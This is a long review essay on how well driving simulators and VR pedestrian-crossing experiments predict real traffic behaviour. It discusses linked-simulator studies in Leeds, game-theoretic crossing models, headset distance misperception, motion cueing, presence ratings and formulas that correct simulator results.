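Pedestrians filmed in real traffic face cars that could hit them, cross because they want to get somewhere, and have no researcher to please. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) prefer recordings from drones and roadside cameras to those from instrumented cars, whose drivers know about the equipment and may behave as they think the researchers expect.

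Recording real traffic can also capture danger that would be unethical to stage. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues, 2024) uses accident records to choose sites where near misses are likely. Its pole-mounted laser scanners can record a junction for weeks, whereas a simulator run lasts an hour at most and covers one instructed person. But the scanners do not record lights or colours, so they could not show whether a car's external display was on.

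Researchers have less control over observed traffic than over a simulator, where they decide how far away the car is when the pedestrian reaches the kerb. On a street, a hidden cause can affect both the situation and its outcome. Drivers in a hurry, for example, may drive faster and also be less willing to stop. Pedestrians would then let fast cars go first more often, even if they paid no attention to speed. The researcher also sees each person only once and has to guess their age from the footage.

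When behaviour in the simulator differs from behaviour on film, the cause may be the simulator, the people, the street or the instructions. A match is also ambiguous because two differences can cancel out.

### A driver and a pedestrian in linked simulators

In most VR crossing experiments, a program drives the car, so the pedestrian has no human driver to negotiate with. Distributed simulation links simulators so that two or more people can interact in the same virtual street. Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, compared a distributed simulation experiment run in Leeds with filmed traffic from the same city. To their knowledge, nobody had validated the method before.

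The experiment paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians. Each driver sat in a Jaguar cab on a moving platform, inside a dome with a 300-degree view. Each pedestrian walked in the University of Leeds CAVE and appeared to the driver as a set of pink spheres. A virtual bus stop hid the road until a tone told the pedestrian to step up to the kerb, where the two first saw each other. Either could go first. The researchers asked both to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

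Each pair did this 40 times, with varying time gaps. The time gap is the number of seconds the car would need to reach the crossing at its current speed. Some crossings had zebra stripes and others were unmarked. The pedestrian crossed one lane to a refuge in the middle of the road, a layout engineers call a staggered crossing.

The team collected the street data with camera sensors mounted on light poles at two zebra crossings, a staggered one on Belle Isle Road and an ordinary two-lane one on Queensway. They recorded for a week at each crossing in May 2022. An algorithm picked out 813 cases in which a car and a pedestrian reached the crossing within seven seconds of each other. The researchers then watched the video and discarded 251, leaving 319 encounters at the staggered crossing and 243 at the ordinary one.

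In 131 of the discarded cases, more than half, the car went first and the pedestrian had neither turned towards the crossing nor looked at it. Excluding these cases is sensible, because the pedestrians may not have wanted to cross, but it affects the results. In Kalantari (2023), the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, pedestrians went first in 429 of the 562 remaining cases, or 76%. Including the 131 would have lowered this to 62%.

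### What matched and what did not

The share of pedestrians who went first rose with the time gap both in simulation and on the street. Across the time gaps, the simulated shares correlated with the street shares at 0.94 for the staggered crossing and 0.90 for the ordinary one. Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the simulators had good relative validity.

The correlations only weakly support this. Their p-values imply that each was calculated from five points, presumably one per time gap. Almost any simulator would show more people crossing when the car is further away, and two rising curves will correlate strongly even if one is far above the other.

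The team also compared the shares directly, which is more informative. At the staggered crossing, they differed significantly only at five seconds, where fewer people went first on the street than in the simulator. Kalantari and colleagues suspect sensor errors or some unknown factor. They call all the differences small because none exceeded 0.35 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of effect size. A difference of 0.35 could mean 77% against 90%, which might matter to an engineer programming a car to brake.

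Other features of the two settings differed more:

| | Linked simulators | Leeds streets |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the staggered crossing | 4.55 m | 2.5 m |
| Car's speed when the encounter began | mostly 12–15 m/s | mostly 0–12 m/s |
| Average time a driver lost by giving way | 4.49 s | 2.56 s |
| Pedestrians' walking speed | slower | faster |
| Effect of age on walking speed | none found (everyone was 19–34) | older people walked more slowly |

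The matching shares are harder to interpret because the simulated crossing was longer. At 1.4 metres a second, a pedestrian needs 1.8 seconds to cross the 2.5-metre lane on Belle Isle Road and 3.3 seconds to cross the 4.55-metre lane in the simulator. A pedestrian who set off with a three-second gap would clear the lane on Belle Isle Road before the car arrived, but would still be in the simulated lane unless the driver slowed. So volunteers who crossed as often as people on the street were accepting a smaller margin, or relying more on the driver to stop.

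The longer crossing might also explain much of the drivers' extra delay, since walking another two metres takes about 1.5 seconds. Kalantari and colleagues instead suggest that telling both people to hurry may have made them compete for priority, and that drivers may brake and accelerate differently in a simulator. They attribute the slower walking to a weaker sense of risk, but the starting position may also have contributed. The volunteers began each crossing from the kerb, while people on the street often reached it already walking, and those who approached faster also crossed faster.

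The comparison also does not settle whether people in VR judge a car by its distance and neglect its speed, as two staged experiments had suggested. On the Leeds streets, each extra metre per second of the car's speed cut the odds that the pedestrian went first by about a quarter at the same distance. In the simulator, drivers kept close to the 30 mph limit, so a longer time gap nearly always meant a longer distance. A volunteer who looked only at distance would have produced almost the same results as one who judged the time gap correctly.

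The team also could not compare how long people waited or how quickly they set off, because the layouts were too different. The staged comparison in Munich had found its half-second delay in that measure.

### Moving fitted models from the simulator to the street

Kalantari and colleagues had already used the simulator data to choose between mathematical models of who goes first. In a second check, they tested whether the street data would lead to the same choice. This check is more relevant than the first to data meant for prediction software.

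The models come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else does. The driver and the pedestrian can each pass or wait, which gives four outcomes. Each person's payoff for an outcome depends on their lost time and their risk. Risk is calculated as one divided by the time gap, so a three-second gap counts as twice as risky as a six-second one.

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, compared five models. Four came from combining two sets of payoffs, one adapted from earlier work and one the team had revised, with two accounts of how people choose. In a Nash equilibrium, neither person could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. In a dual accumulator, both people start undecided. Each repeatedly guesses what the other will do and shifts towards the action with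 the highest payoff if that guess is right, until the preferences settle. The fifth model was a logit, a standard formula that calculates the probability of crossing from the time gap and the pedestrian's waiting time.

On the simulator data, the model with the revised payoffs and the accumulator had the lowest error. Its error was 70% smaller at zebra crossings and 67% smaller at unmarked crossings than that of the model with the older payoffs and a Nash equilibrium.

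The team then slightly changed the logit and the revised payoffs, and fitted all five models to the Leeds street data. The table gives each model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Ordinary zebra | Staggered zebra | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
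| Revised payoffs, accumulator | 116.2 | 273.5 | 366.7 |
| Older payoffs, accumulator | 111.6 | 271.8 | 371.3 |
| Older payoffs, Nash equilibrium | 129.6 | 247.3 | 375.4 |
| Logit | 119.8 | 242.9 | 376.9 |
| Revised payoffs, Nash equilibrium | 159.7 | 289.1 | 459.1 |

The model that ranked first on the simulator data also ranked first on the observed data from both crossings combined, though by a much smaller margin. Kalantari and colleagues describe the model choice as similar but not identical. At the staggered crossing, the layout the simulator copied, the same model ranked fourth of five, though it did better there on another measure, the error in the average crossing curve.

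Some of this may be a computing problem. A model fitted separately to each crossing should fit at least as well, in total, as the same model fitted to both at once. But the winning model's separate fits are worse than its joint fit, so the fitting program probably did not find the best parameter values for one or both crossings.

The models were also harder to tell apart on the street data, which have only one encounter per person, so the team could fit the models only to the average pedestrian. In the simulator, each pair had 40 encounters, so the team could fit a model to each pair. The pairs varied a great deal, and nine of the 32 pedestrians went first at the zebra crossing every time, however close the car was.

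These comparisons test only whether the simulator leads researchers to the right kind of model. The thesis reports a harder test, in which Kalantari used each model's parameter values from the simulator to predict the 562 street encounters. None of the models predicted them well. One reason may be waiting time, which strongly affected the volunteers' decisions. People on the street rarely waited more than five seconds, so Kalantari set waiting time to zero for the prediction. Kalantari also used the simulator values for both unmarked and zebra crossings.

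The model may have failed because the conditions were different, so the failure does not prove that the volunteers behaved unrealistically. But an automated car that relied on such a model would also meet different conditions.

Applying a model fitted to simulator data to observed traffic is a stronger test than comparing averages, because the model specifies how distance, speed and waiting combine. Several wrong rules could reproduce the same five percentages, but few would also predict hundreds of unstaged encounters. The test is also close to the most demanding use of simulator data, training the software in a car. On the Leeds evidence, a developer might reasonably use linked simulators to choose a model's form, then estimate its parameters from street recordings.

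### Checking the model inside the car

Siebinga and colleagues want developers to make this kind of check routine for automated cars that predict how other drivers will react to them. Before merging, for example, such a car uses its built-in model of a human driver to estimate whether the driver behind will slow down, and it chooses its action accordingly.

Developers usually demonstrate these cars in simple simulations. In some, another driver model plays the human, and often nobody has checked that model either. In others, a volunteer steers a car seen from above, as in a video game, with no risk and no sense of motion. Testing the finished system on a road could be dangerous, and high-quality driving simulators are expensive and still differ from real driving. Siebinga and colleagues therefore propose testing the driver model alone on recordings of natural driving, in addition to the usual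 simulation and before anyone puts it in a car. Their workflow has three steps:

1. Choose recordings of people who did not know about them, and extract every example of a type of situation, such as all lane changes. Selecting by details such as a minimum speed would remove some of the variety that the model has to cope with.
2. Compare what the model does with what the human did in the same situation, for instance whether it changes lane, stays behind the car ahead or crashes. This is the tactical check, and behaviour that no human in the data shows counts as a failure.
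3. For the remaining cases, compare how the model does it, using measures that earlier research on drivers has shown to matter, such as the distance to other cars or the length of a lane change. This is the operational check.

The tactical check comes first because a low average position error can hide an absurd prediction. If a real driver passes close beside another car, a model whose path is off by half a metre may predict a collision, even though half a metre looks like a good score.

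Siebinga and colleagues consider an imperfect model good enough if the car can still drive safely when the prediction is wrong by the largest amount its developers accept. The developers have to set that amount separately for each system. It serves the same purpose as the margin in an equivalence test, but comes with a concrete way of choosing it.

Siebinga and colleagues tried the workflow on a driver model that they rebuilt from an earlier automated-driving project. The model assumes that each driver maximises a reward, which is a weighted sum of terms for keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. A program infers each driver's weights from recordings of that driver on a motorway. The model made the right tactical choice in only 40% of its predictions, and it did not carry out its manoeuvres as human drivers do.

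This model learned its weights from real drivers, so the failure did not come from simulator data. Evidently, a model trained on natural driving still needs to be tested against it. But the case study covers only one model, and Siebinga and colleagues did not determine how much its errors would harm any particular car.

### A model that questionnaires vouch for

Current practice often stops well short of this. In the experiment behind *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, volunteers in headsets walked through a virtual street modelled on the shopping streets of Delft. Automated shuttles approached them at 45, 90 or 135 degrees, alone or in pairs, and either gave way or did not. The team trained a model to predict each person's path from their recent movement. Adding information about their gaze and the situation reduced the error in the predicted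 final position by 8.47%.

The team tested the model on VR walks like the ones it was trained on, so the improvement applies to people in that virtual street. They rely on participants' questionnaire answers to extend the result to real streets.

The questionnaires can reveal reasons to doubt the data. A volunteer who felt ill may have walked slowly because of the headset, and one who never found the shuttle convincing may have ignored it. Answers about trust and walking habits also show whether the volunteers were unusual. But even answers that raise no doubts cannot show that people took the same paths or kept the same distances as they would on a street.

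Gaze is particularly risky to leave unchecked. Participants at Alcalá seemed to look at the virtual car for longer than the real one, so a model trained on gaze in VR might learn a habit that people do not have on the street.

The team had good reason to use VR, because existing recordings of real pedestrians contain no eye tracking. They could still test part of the model on real data, because their experiment includes versions that use head direction instead of gaze, which cameras on cars can estimate. A version trained in VR could be tested on filmed pedestrians, as the indoor walking models trained on *LocoVR* were tested on paths in physical rooms.

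### People around driverless cars

Now that automated cars drive on public roads, researchers can also film how people behave around them. The cars' own sensors supply most of the data so far.

Earlier studies had led to conflicting predictions. *Wait or cross?* reports an Australian survey by Zhao and colleagues (2022) in which 493 people said they would be more likely to take risks crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one, and thought crossing in front of the automated car less dangerous. But Kalantari's thesis summarises a linked-simulator experiment by Lyu and colleagues in which pedestrians crossed less often in front of an automated car that did not brake than in front of a human-driven one. The human drivers had been told to yield to anyone who stepped out, so the difference may come from how the cars behaved.

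Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, studied near-collisions in Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 short traffic recordings from six American cities. They trained one model on pedestrians' encounters with the automated test car that made the recordings and another on encounters with human-driven cars. Pedestrians reacted faster to the automated car, crossed more slowly in front of it and gave way to it more often.

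This is the opposite of what the Australians said they would do. But the evidence is indirect, because several results come from encounters that the trained models generated. It is also unclear how many pedestrians noticed that the car was automated, although its sensors were visible.

Drivers may cut in more boldly in front of autonomous vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from the cars of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers, and the difference remained in cases with similar speeds. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers exploit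 a car they expect to give way, as a game-theoretic analysis had predicted, or have learned that it brakes reliably.

The smaller gaps may not be more dangerous. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the two cars were not getting closer, and the car cutting in was typically faster. Gaps under five metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1%) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). The detector may also have counted some movements that were not full lane changes, since the median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the detector's minimum of 0.5.

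Recordings of real traffic can be unrepresentative. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Mahmassani, 2025) compared the Waymo data with independent recordings of driverless cars in Phoenix. In all three situations examined (leaving traffic lights, following another car and changing lane), behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range in the Waymo data. A simulator that matched the Waymo data could therefore still be wrong about Phoenix. Real data also do not guarantee good predictions. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) used nuScenes, another public collection, to model how pedestrians adjust their steps near automated cars, and the model's predictions were only moderately accurate.

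These studies do not settle whether simulator findings about automated cars hold on the street, because none took an effect from a simulator experiment and looked for it in traffic. A team could do this by building a VR copy of a crossing on a driverless taxi route and filming the real crossing from a pole for a few weeks. Volunteers in VR and passers-by on the street would both encounter automated and human-driven cars, so the team could compare how much the type of car changed behaviour in each setting.

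Some behaviour around driverless taxis would be hard to produce in any laboratory. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, reports that a crowd in San Francisco cheered as men climbed onto a Waymo car and jumped off, while three of the cars were blocked. An experiment in which volunteers follow instructions one at a time does not include such a crowd.

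The cars can also behave differently from those in experiments. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who stepped onto a marked crossing and, in one week, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that did not stop for him. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. One person's week cannot show how often this happens, but someone who lives on that street will learn to expect different behaviour from the cars than the volunteers at Alcalá did, because the car there stopped in every crossing task.

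## What causes the gap and what narrows it

Researchers have proposed many causes for the gap between simulated and real behaviour but have tested few of them in isolation. The evidence is strongest for misjudged distances in headsets and missing motion in driving simulators. Researchers mostly offer the absence of danger and participants' awareness of being watched as explanations after seeing a difference.

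### Distances look shorter in a headset

The usual test of distance perception is blind walking, in which a person looks at a target on the floor, closes their eyes and walks to where they think it is. People do this fairly accurately in a real room but tend to stop short in a headset. *Perceiving distance in virtual reality* (Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer, 2023) reports that people judged distances, on average, at 74% of their true value in studies from 1993 to 2012 and at about 82% with the newest headsets. The second figure comes from *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality* (Kelly, 2023).

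Averages like these measure headset error accurately only if people judge real distances perfectly, which they do not always do. In *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2*, 93 people judged distances of 1 to 5 metres by walking them, either in a real classroom or in a copy of it shown in one of the two headsets. They walked 88% of the true distance in the classroom, 68% in the Quest and 70% in the Quest 2. People in the headsets therefore walked about a fifth less than those in the real room. The Alcalá team used the Quest 2 for its virtual crossing.

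The headset causes part of the error in judging distance, whatever it displays. *How Video Passthrough Headsets Influence Perception of Self and Others* (2024) tested headsets that show wearers their real surroundings through cameras. People underestimated distances by 21 centimetres more while wearing one than just after taking it off. Masnadi, Pfeil and colleagues varied only the field of view within a single headset, and their 56 participants judged distances more accurately with a wider horizontal view. Changing the vertical view made no significant difference.

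Better graphics seem to matter less. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people walked about half the true distance at every level of graphics quality. Kurpinar, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation*, pooled studies from 2014 to 2024 and identified the headset's weight as the significant factor. This is weaker evidence than a test within one headset would give, because lighter headsets may differ from heavier ones in other ways. Creem-Regehr and colleagues conclude that no single factor fully explains the error.

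Pedestrians in headsets would be too cautious if they judged gaps by distance, because an approaching car looks closer than it is. They would accept gaps that are too short if they instead compared the time the car needs to arrive with the time they need to cross. If every distance shrinks by a fifth, the car also seems to move a fifth slower, so its arrival time seems unchanged. But a lane 3.5 metres wide would look 2.8 metres wide, and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would expect to cross it in 2.0 seconds instead of 2.5.

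The same error could therefore explain why people in a headset rejected more gaps in Munich and why Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back too late. Neither experiment tested this explanation, which also assumes that the error is uniform across distances. The classroom targets were at most 5 metres away, while the cars that matter are 20 metres away or more. Researchers have shown that people misjudge distance in headsets, but they have only inferred that this affects crossing. The evidence on speed is weaker, because studies disagree about whether virtual cars seem too fast.

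### Forces that the driver cannot feel

Motion is easier to study, because a researcher can switch it off without changing the rest of the simulator. *An Objective Assessment of the Utility of a Driving Simulator* did this with eight Jaguar Land Rover employees who had driven the same manoeuvres on a snow-covered track in Sweden. In the slalom, the rate of small steering corrections was 0.69 standard deviations higher in the full simulator than on the track, and 1.41 higher with the motion off, which suggests that drivers correct more often when they can't feel the car slide.

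In another manoeuvre, drivers went round a circle as fast as possible. They averaged 49 km/h in the simulator, whether or not the cabin moved, and 44 km/h on the track. The likely cause of the difference was the simulated snow, which had more grip than the real snow. The grip a car needs in a circle equals v²/(gr), where v is speed, r the radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. This gives about 0.27 on the track and 0.35 in the simulator. The drivers may have behaved normally for the surface they were given, in which case improving the cabin's motion would not have closed the gap.

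El Hamdani, Bouchner and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity Assessment of Motion Platform Cueing*, varied the strength of the simulator's motion. Twenty-four people accelerated to 120 km/h and then braked smoothly to a stop line, once each with no, moderate and strong motion. One dropped out with motion sickness. With moderate motion, drivers tended to pump the brake pedal, which would be very uncomfortable in a real car. With strong motion, most braked earlier and more steadily, as the drivers on a real track had done.

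This supports the idea that missing forces distort braking, but the real-world data came from only five runs by two members of the laboratory, who were trying to reproduce the simulator task. Some volunteers also overshot the stop line when the simulator's motion was strong.

Even a good platform can only partly reproduce braking. It tips the cabin forward so that gravity pulls the driver towards the windscreen, and a tilt of θ degrees simulates a deceleration of 9.8 × sin θ m/s². El Hamdani and colleagues put the feasible tilt at around 20 degrees, which gives 3.4 m/s². In their study, drivers on the real track braked at up to about 4 m/s², which would need a tilt of 24 degrees. Drivers in the simulator reached peaks of almost 10 m/s², mostly in the last moments before stopping, when the platform could not convey how hard they were braking.

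Engineers therefore have to compromise, and the truck simulator study *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) notes that the right compromise depends on the application. Missing motion can also make a task look easier than it is. *Bumpy Ride?* (2025) cites a comparison of in-car touchscreens in which people were about as accurate in a simple simulator as in a real vehicle, but slower at selecting items in the vehicle. A designer who tested a menu in a simulator without motion might overestimate how quickly drivers could use it.

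### Danger, novelty and being watched

The lack of danger is the most intuitive explanation for unrealistic behaviour. Hock and colleagues report the common criticism that simulators show what people can do in a hazardous situation but not what they would choose to do. They also suggest that some participants may care more about a high score in Tetris than about taking control of a simulated car.

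No experiment can isolate this cause completely, because that would expose people to real danger. Some researchers use money as a substitute. In one scheme that Hock and colleagues describe, participants earned 9 euros if they drove manually as fast as allowed and 6 euros if they left the automation on throughout. Hock and colleagues recommend deducting money for crashes and traffic violations. Such deductions may make participants more careful than real drivers are. Payment schemes can show that people respond to incentives, but only a comparison with driving on the road could show that the incentives make their behaviour more realistic.

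The lack of danger can't be the whole explanation, because the crossing studies often found people more hesitant in VR than on a test track.

There is better evidence that novelty contributes to the gap. Hock and colleagues cite work suggesting that drivers stop improving in a simulator after about five minutes of practice, or about eight if they are over 65. Jamson and Smith (2003), in *Are You Used to It Yet*, argue that drivers in a fixed-base simulator have to adapt their braking because they lack some of the visual and physical cues of a real car. Data from a first attempt therefore partly reflect how well someone copes with an unfamiliar machine. Practice will not make people familiar with automated cars, however. A volunteer may leave the automation on to see what it does, and Hock and colleagues warn that this curiosity can last beyond the training drive.

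Being watched affects how people behave in real tests as well as simulated ones, so it causes a gap only if its effect differs between the two. In several road studies, a driving instructor or researcher sat in the car, which may slow people more than a researcher watching a simulator does. This could explain some of the tendency to drive faster in simulators. A team could check by having the same people drive a road route twice, once with an observer in the car and once with only a hidden recorder, after they had agreed to both.

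### Pictures that lag and people who drop out

A low frame rate or a delay could affect behaviour because the picture lags behind the person's movements. The Alcalá headset showed as few as 15 frames a second. A person who turned their head at 100 degrees a second to look for the car would see a picture up to 7 degrees out of date. At 90 frames a second, the error from the frame rate would be about 1 degree. Martín Serrano and colleagues did not vary the frame rate, so its share of their gap is unknown.

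According to Hock and colleagues, 80% to 90% of participants in simulator studies report some symptoms of simulator sickness. They found evidence that sickness mostly doesn't affect speed and lane keeping, but nausea can distract people, reduce their motivation or lead them to avoid tasks they find unpleasant. Fixed-base simulators cause more sickness than moving ones, and automated driving may cause more than manual driving because passengers can't anticipate the car's path. The briefing also matters, because people who expect to feel ill are more likely to.

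Dropout can create a gap between simulator and road results even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose each person drives the same way in the simulator as on the road, but one person in five gets too ill to finish the simulator session. If those people drive at 90 km/h and the rest at 100 km/h, the average is 98 km/h on the road and 100 km/h in the simulator. Researchers can remove this false gap of 2 km/h by excluding the dropouts from both averages, but the result then covers only people who tolerate simulators.

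How the cabin moves can affect who stays in the sample. In *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025), one participant dropped out under the best motion setting, compared with six and four under two others.

### Whether a stronger feeling of presence helps

Researchers usually measure presence with a questionnaire. One, the ITC-Sense of Presence Inventory, has 44 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers yield four scores: the sense of being in a physical space, engagement, how natural and believable the environment seems ("ecological validity"), and negative effects such as nausea. Because these are not combined into a single presence score, researchers who report that a simulator produces "high presence" need to specify the scale.

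The evidence is mixed on whether people who feel present in a simulation behave as they would in reality. Much of it concerns ratings of realism, which are related to presence but not the same. In the Swedish winter experiment, drivers rated the slalom 72% realistic in the full simulator, 60% without steering forces and 40% without motion. Their steering was also closest to real steering in the full simulator and furthest from it without motion. But in the circle, turning off the motion lowered the rating from 65% to 42%, while the mismatch with real driving stayed about the same.

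El Hamdani and colleagues found that drivers rated the moderate motion as the most realistic but braked more naturally with the strong motion. A manufacturer that relied on these ratings to tune its simulator would have chosen the worse setting for studying braking.

A direct test would be to measure the same people in simulation and in the real world, then check whether those who felt more present showed a smaller gap. With 20 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 reliably would take about 85 people, more than most validation studies recruit. Until someone runs such a test, a high presence score remains weak evidence that behaviour is realistic.

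### A headset in a moving car

Some set-ups simulate only part of the experience. A person can wear a headset while riding in a real car, so the forces are real and only the view is virtual. In a vehicle-in-the-loop simulator, a driver controls a real car on an empty track while a display adds virtual traffic or obstacles. The driver feels the brakes and steering but cannot hit anything. *High Speed Emulation in a Vehicle-in-the-Loop Driving Simulator* (2022) extends the method to emulate higher speeds.

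In *On-road Virtual Reality Autonomous Vehicle (VRAV) Simulator*, Zou, O'Hern and colleagues compared wearing a headset in a moving car with three alternatives. Twenty-eight people rode along a one-kilometre road beside an Australian university campus. A partition hid the driver, and the headset showed a car with nobody driving. The same people also rode without the headset and used a stationary laboratory simulator, both with the headset and with three screens. The table gives average scores.

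| | Headset, moving car | No headset, moving car | Headset, laboratory | Screens, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of physical space (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.90 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Ecological validity (out of 5) | 4.01 | 4.55 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Engagement (out of 5) | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| Simulator sickness | 9.8 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 16.0 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
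| Realism (out of 10) | 7.29 | not asked | 7.46 | 4.96 |

Riding in a real car significantly raised the sense of physical space and ecological validity, but most of the increase came from rides without a headset. Among people wearing one, the moving car added only 0.14 points for physical space and 0.16 for ecological validity, and they rated it slightly less realistic than the laboratory. For a team that already owns a headset, a real car seems to add little presence for the considerable effort involved.

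People rated both headset conditions as more engaging than the real ride, so a presence score closer to 5 does not always mean a closer match to reality. A better target would be the score people give the real experience.

Sickness was lower with the headset in the car than in the laboratory, perhaps because real motion matches the picture better. But the scores varied so much between people that the difference could easily be due to chance, and Zou and colleagues had excluded anyone with a history of motion sickness. Participants complained that they could hear real vehicles and rain that the headset did not show.

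Zou and colleagues call their system an effective alternative to conventional simulators, but their study supports this for how a ride feels, not for what drivers do. Participants had no steering wheel because it would have blocked the passenger airbag, so they could not take control, and the team did not measure driving.

Hybrid set-ups could also help isolate the effect of danger. Half of the participants could meet a real foam obstacle and half a virtual one, in the same car on the same track. The forces, steering and road would be identical, but researchers would still have to allow for the headset's effect on how people judge distance.

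### Turning simulator numbers into road numbers

If the gap is stable, a researcher can correct for it instead of removing it. The simplest formula is

road value = a × simulator value + b

where a and b come from people who have driven in both settings. Greek researchers published a set of such "transfer algorithms" in 2013. Twelve trainees, twelve novices and twelve experienced drivers drove on motorways, rural roads and city streets, in an instrumented car and in a simulator. The researchers set a to 1 and used the average difference between the settings as b. They rejected a fitted regression line because it depended too much on the particular drivers.

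Average motorway speed was measured as how far each driver stayed below the 130 km/h limit. All three groups stayed closer to the limit in the simulator than on the road, and the correction was 4.5 km/h for each group. For example, a driver who averages 108 km/h in the simulator is 22 km/h below the limit. The formula adds 4.5 km/h to that gap, so the expected road speed is 26.5 km/h below the limit, or 103.5 km/h.

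That figure is less precise than it looks. The researchers accepted a correction if it brought at least three-quarters of the drivers in a group within 15% of their road value. Here that means a real average of about 99 to 107 km/h for nine drivers in twelve, and possibly a value outside that range for the other three. They also tested the formula on the same drivers whose data produced it, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for new drivers.

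The correction formulas did not transfer well between kinds of driver. For top speed on motorways, novices needed a correction of −5 km/h, while trainees and experienced drivers needed none. For average speed in town, the researchers could correct novices' speeds by 1.5 km/h but found no acceptable formula for experienced drivers. A company that fitted a correction on young employees could therefore make its estimates for other kinds of customer less accurate.

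The method did not work for lane position. During free driving on motorways, some drivers kept a similar position in both settings while others behaved quite differently, so adding one number to everyone's position cannot correct the difference. The researchers suggested that some drivers did not take the simulated risk seriously, but they did not test this.

A constant correction also leaves the spread of behaviour untouched. On the tightest curve in the Spanish speed study, drivers averaged 77.7 km/h in the simulator with a standard deviation of 19.6, and 74.7 km/h on the road with a standard deviation of 8.5. Subtracting the 3 km/h difference turns a simulated speed of 97 km/h into 94. Rescaling the spread as well gives

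74.7 + (8.5 / 19.6) × (97 − 77.7) = 83 km/h

which is far closer to how fast the quicker drivers on the real road went. This matches one distribution to another and doesn't predict what a particular driver will do.

A formula can fail on a new task even when the simulator, the car and the drivers stay the same. In the comparison with a Tesla, a single multiplier worked for resuming control but not for handing it over. A truck with different brakes or a car with a different speedometer error would also need a fresh comparison. Changing the simulator's motion settings would require one too, because El Hamdani and colleagues found that those settings change how people brake.

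### Remedies and the evidence for them

Practice is easy to provide and is the best-supported way to narrow the gap. Creem-Regehr and colleagues report that people judge virtual distances more accurately after walking around with their eyes open, and that the benefit can extend to distances they did not practise. In one experiment, walking among objects 1 to 5 metres away also improved judgements at 7 to 11 metres. Seeing the real place before its virtual copy helps too. Researchers still need to test whether either method makes simulated road crossing more realistic.

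Practice in a simulator can cause sickness, and a person who has adapted to a headset may misjudge distances in a real room afterwards. Researchers should therefore give participants who do both the simulated and real halves of a comparison time to readjust between them, and alternate which half comes first. Practising an emergency also removes the surprise, so practice trials should cover the controls and the automation's normal behaviour but leave out the event under study.

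Matching brightness and sound is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Alcalá team proposed matching its virtual light to the real light but did not test this. Zou and colleagues' participants found that unmatched sounds made a simulation feel less real, but that does not show that matched sounds make people act more naturally. A team could test both remedies together by giving half its volunteers the matched version and comparing each half's behaviour with behaviour on a real street.

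The most reliable remedy is to put some of the volunteers through the real situation as well. Suppose that 200 people cross in VR and 30 of them, chosen at random, also cross on a test track. The 30 show how large the gap is, and the other 170 make the estimate of real behaviour more precise. If scores vary equally in both settings, with standard deviation s and correlation r, the variance of the combined estimate is approximately

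s² × [(1 − r²)/30 + r²/200]

The combined data are as precise as testing about 51 people on the track if the correlation is 0.7, but only about 33 if it is 0.3. The simulator therefore adds little information about average real behaviour unless people who cross late in VR also cross late in reality. If the correlation were as close to zero as the one Groeger and Murphy found for drivers, the other 170 volunteers would add almost nothing.

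The 30 are still worth testing when the correlation is low, because they can reveal that the simulator is wrong. A team should spend the track time on the comparison its decision depends on. For example, a manufacturer choosing between two displays should show both on the track, because measuring only ordinary crossing would not test the difference between them.
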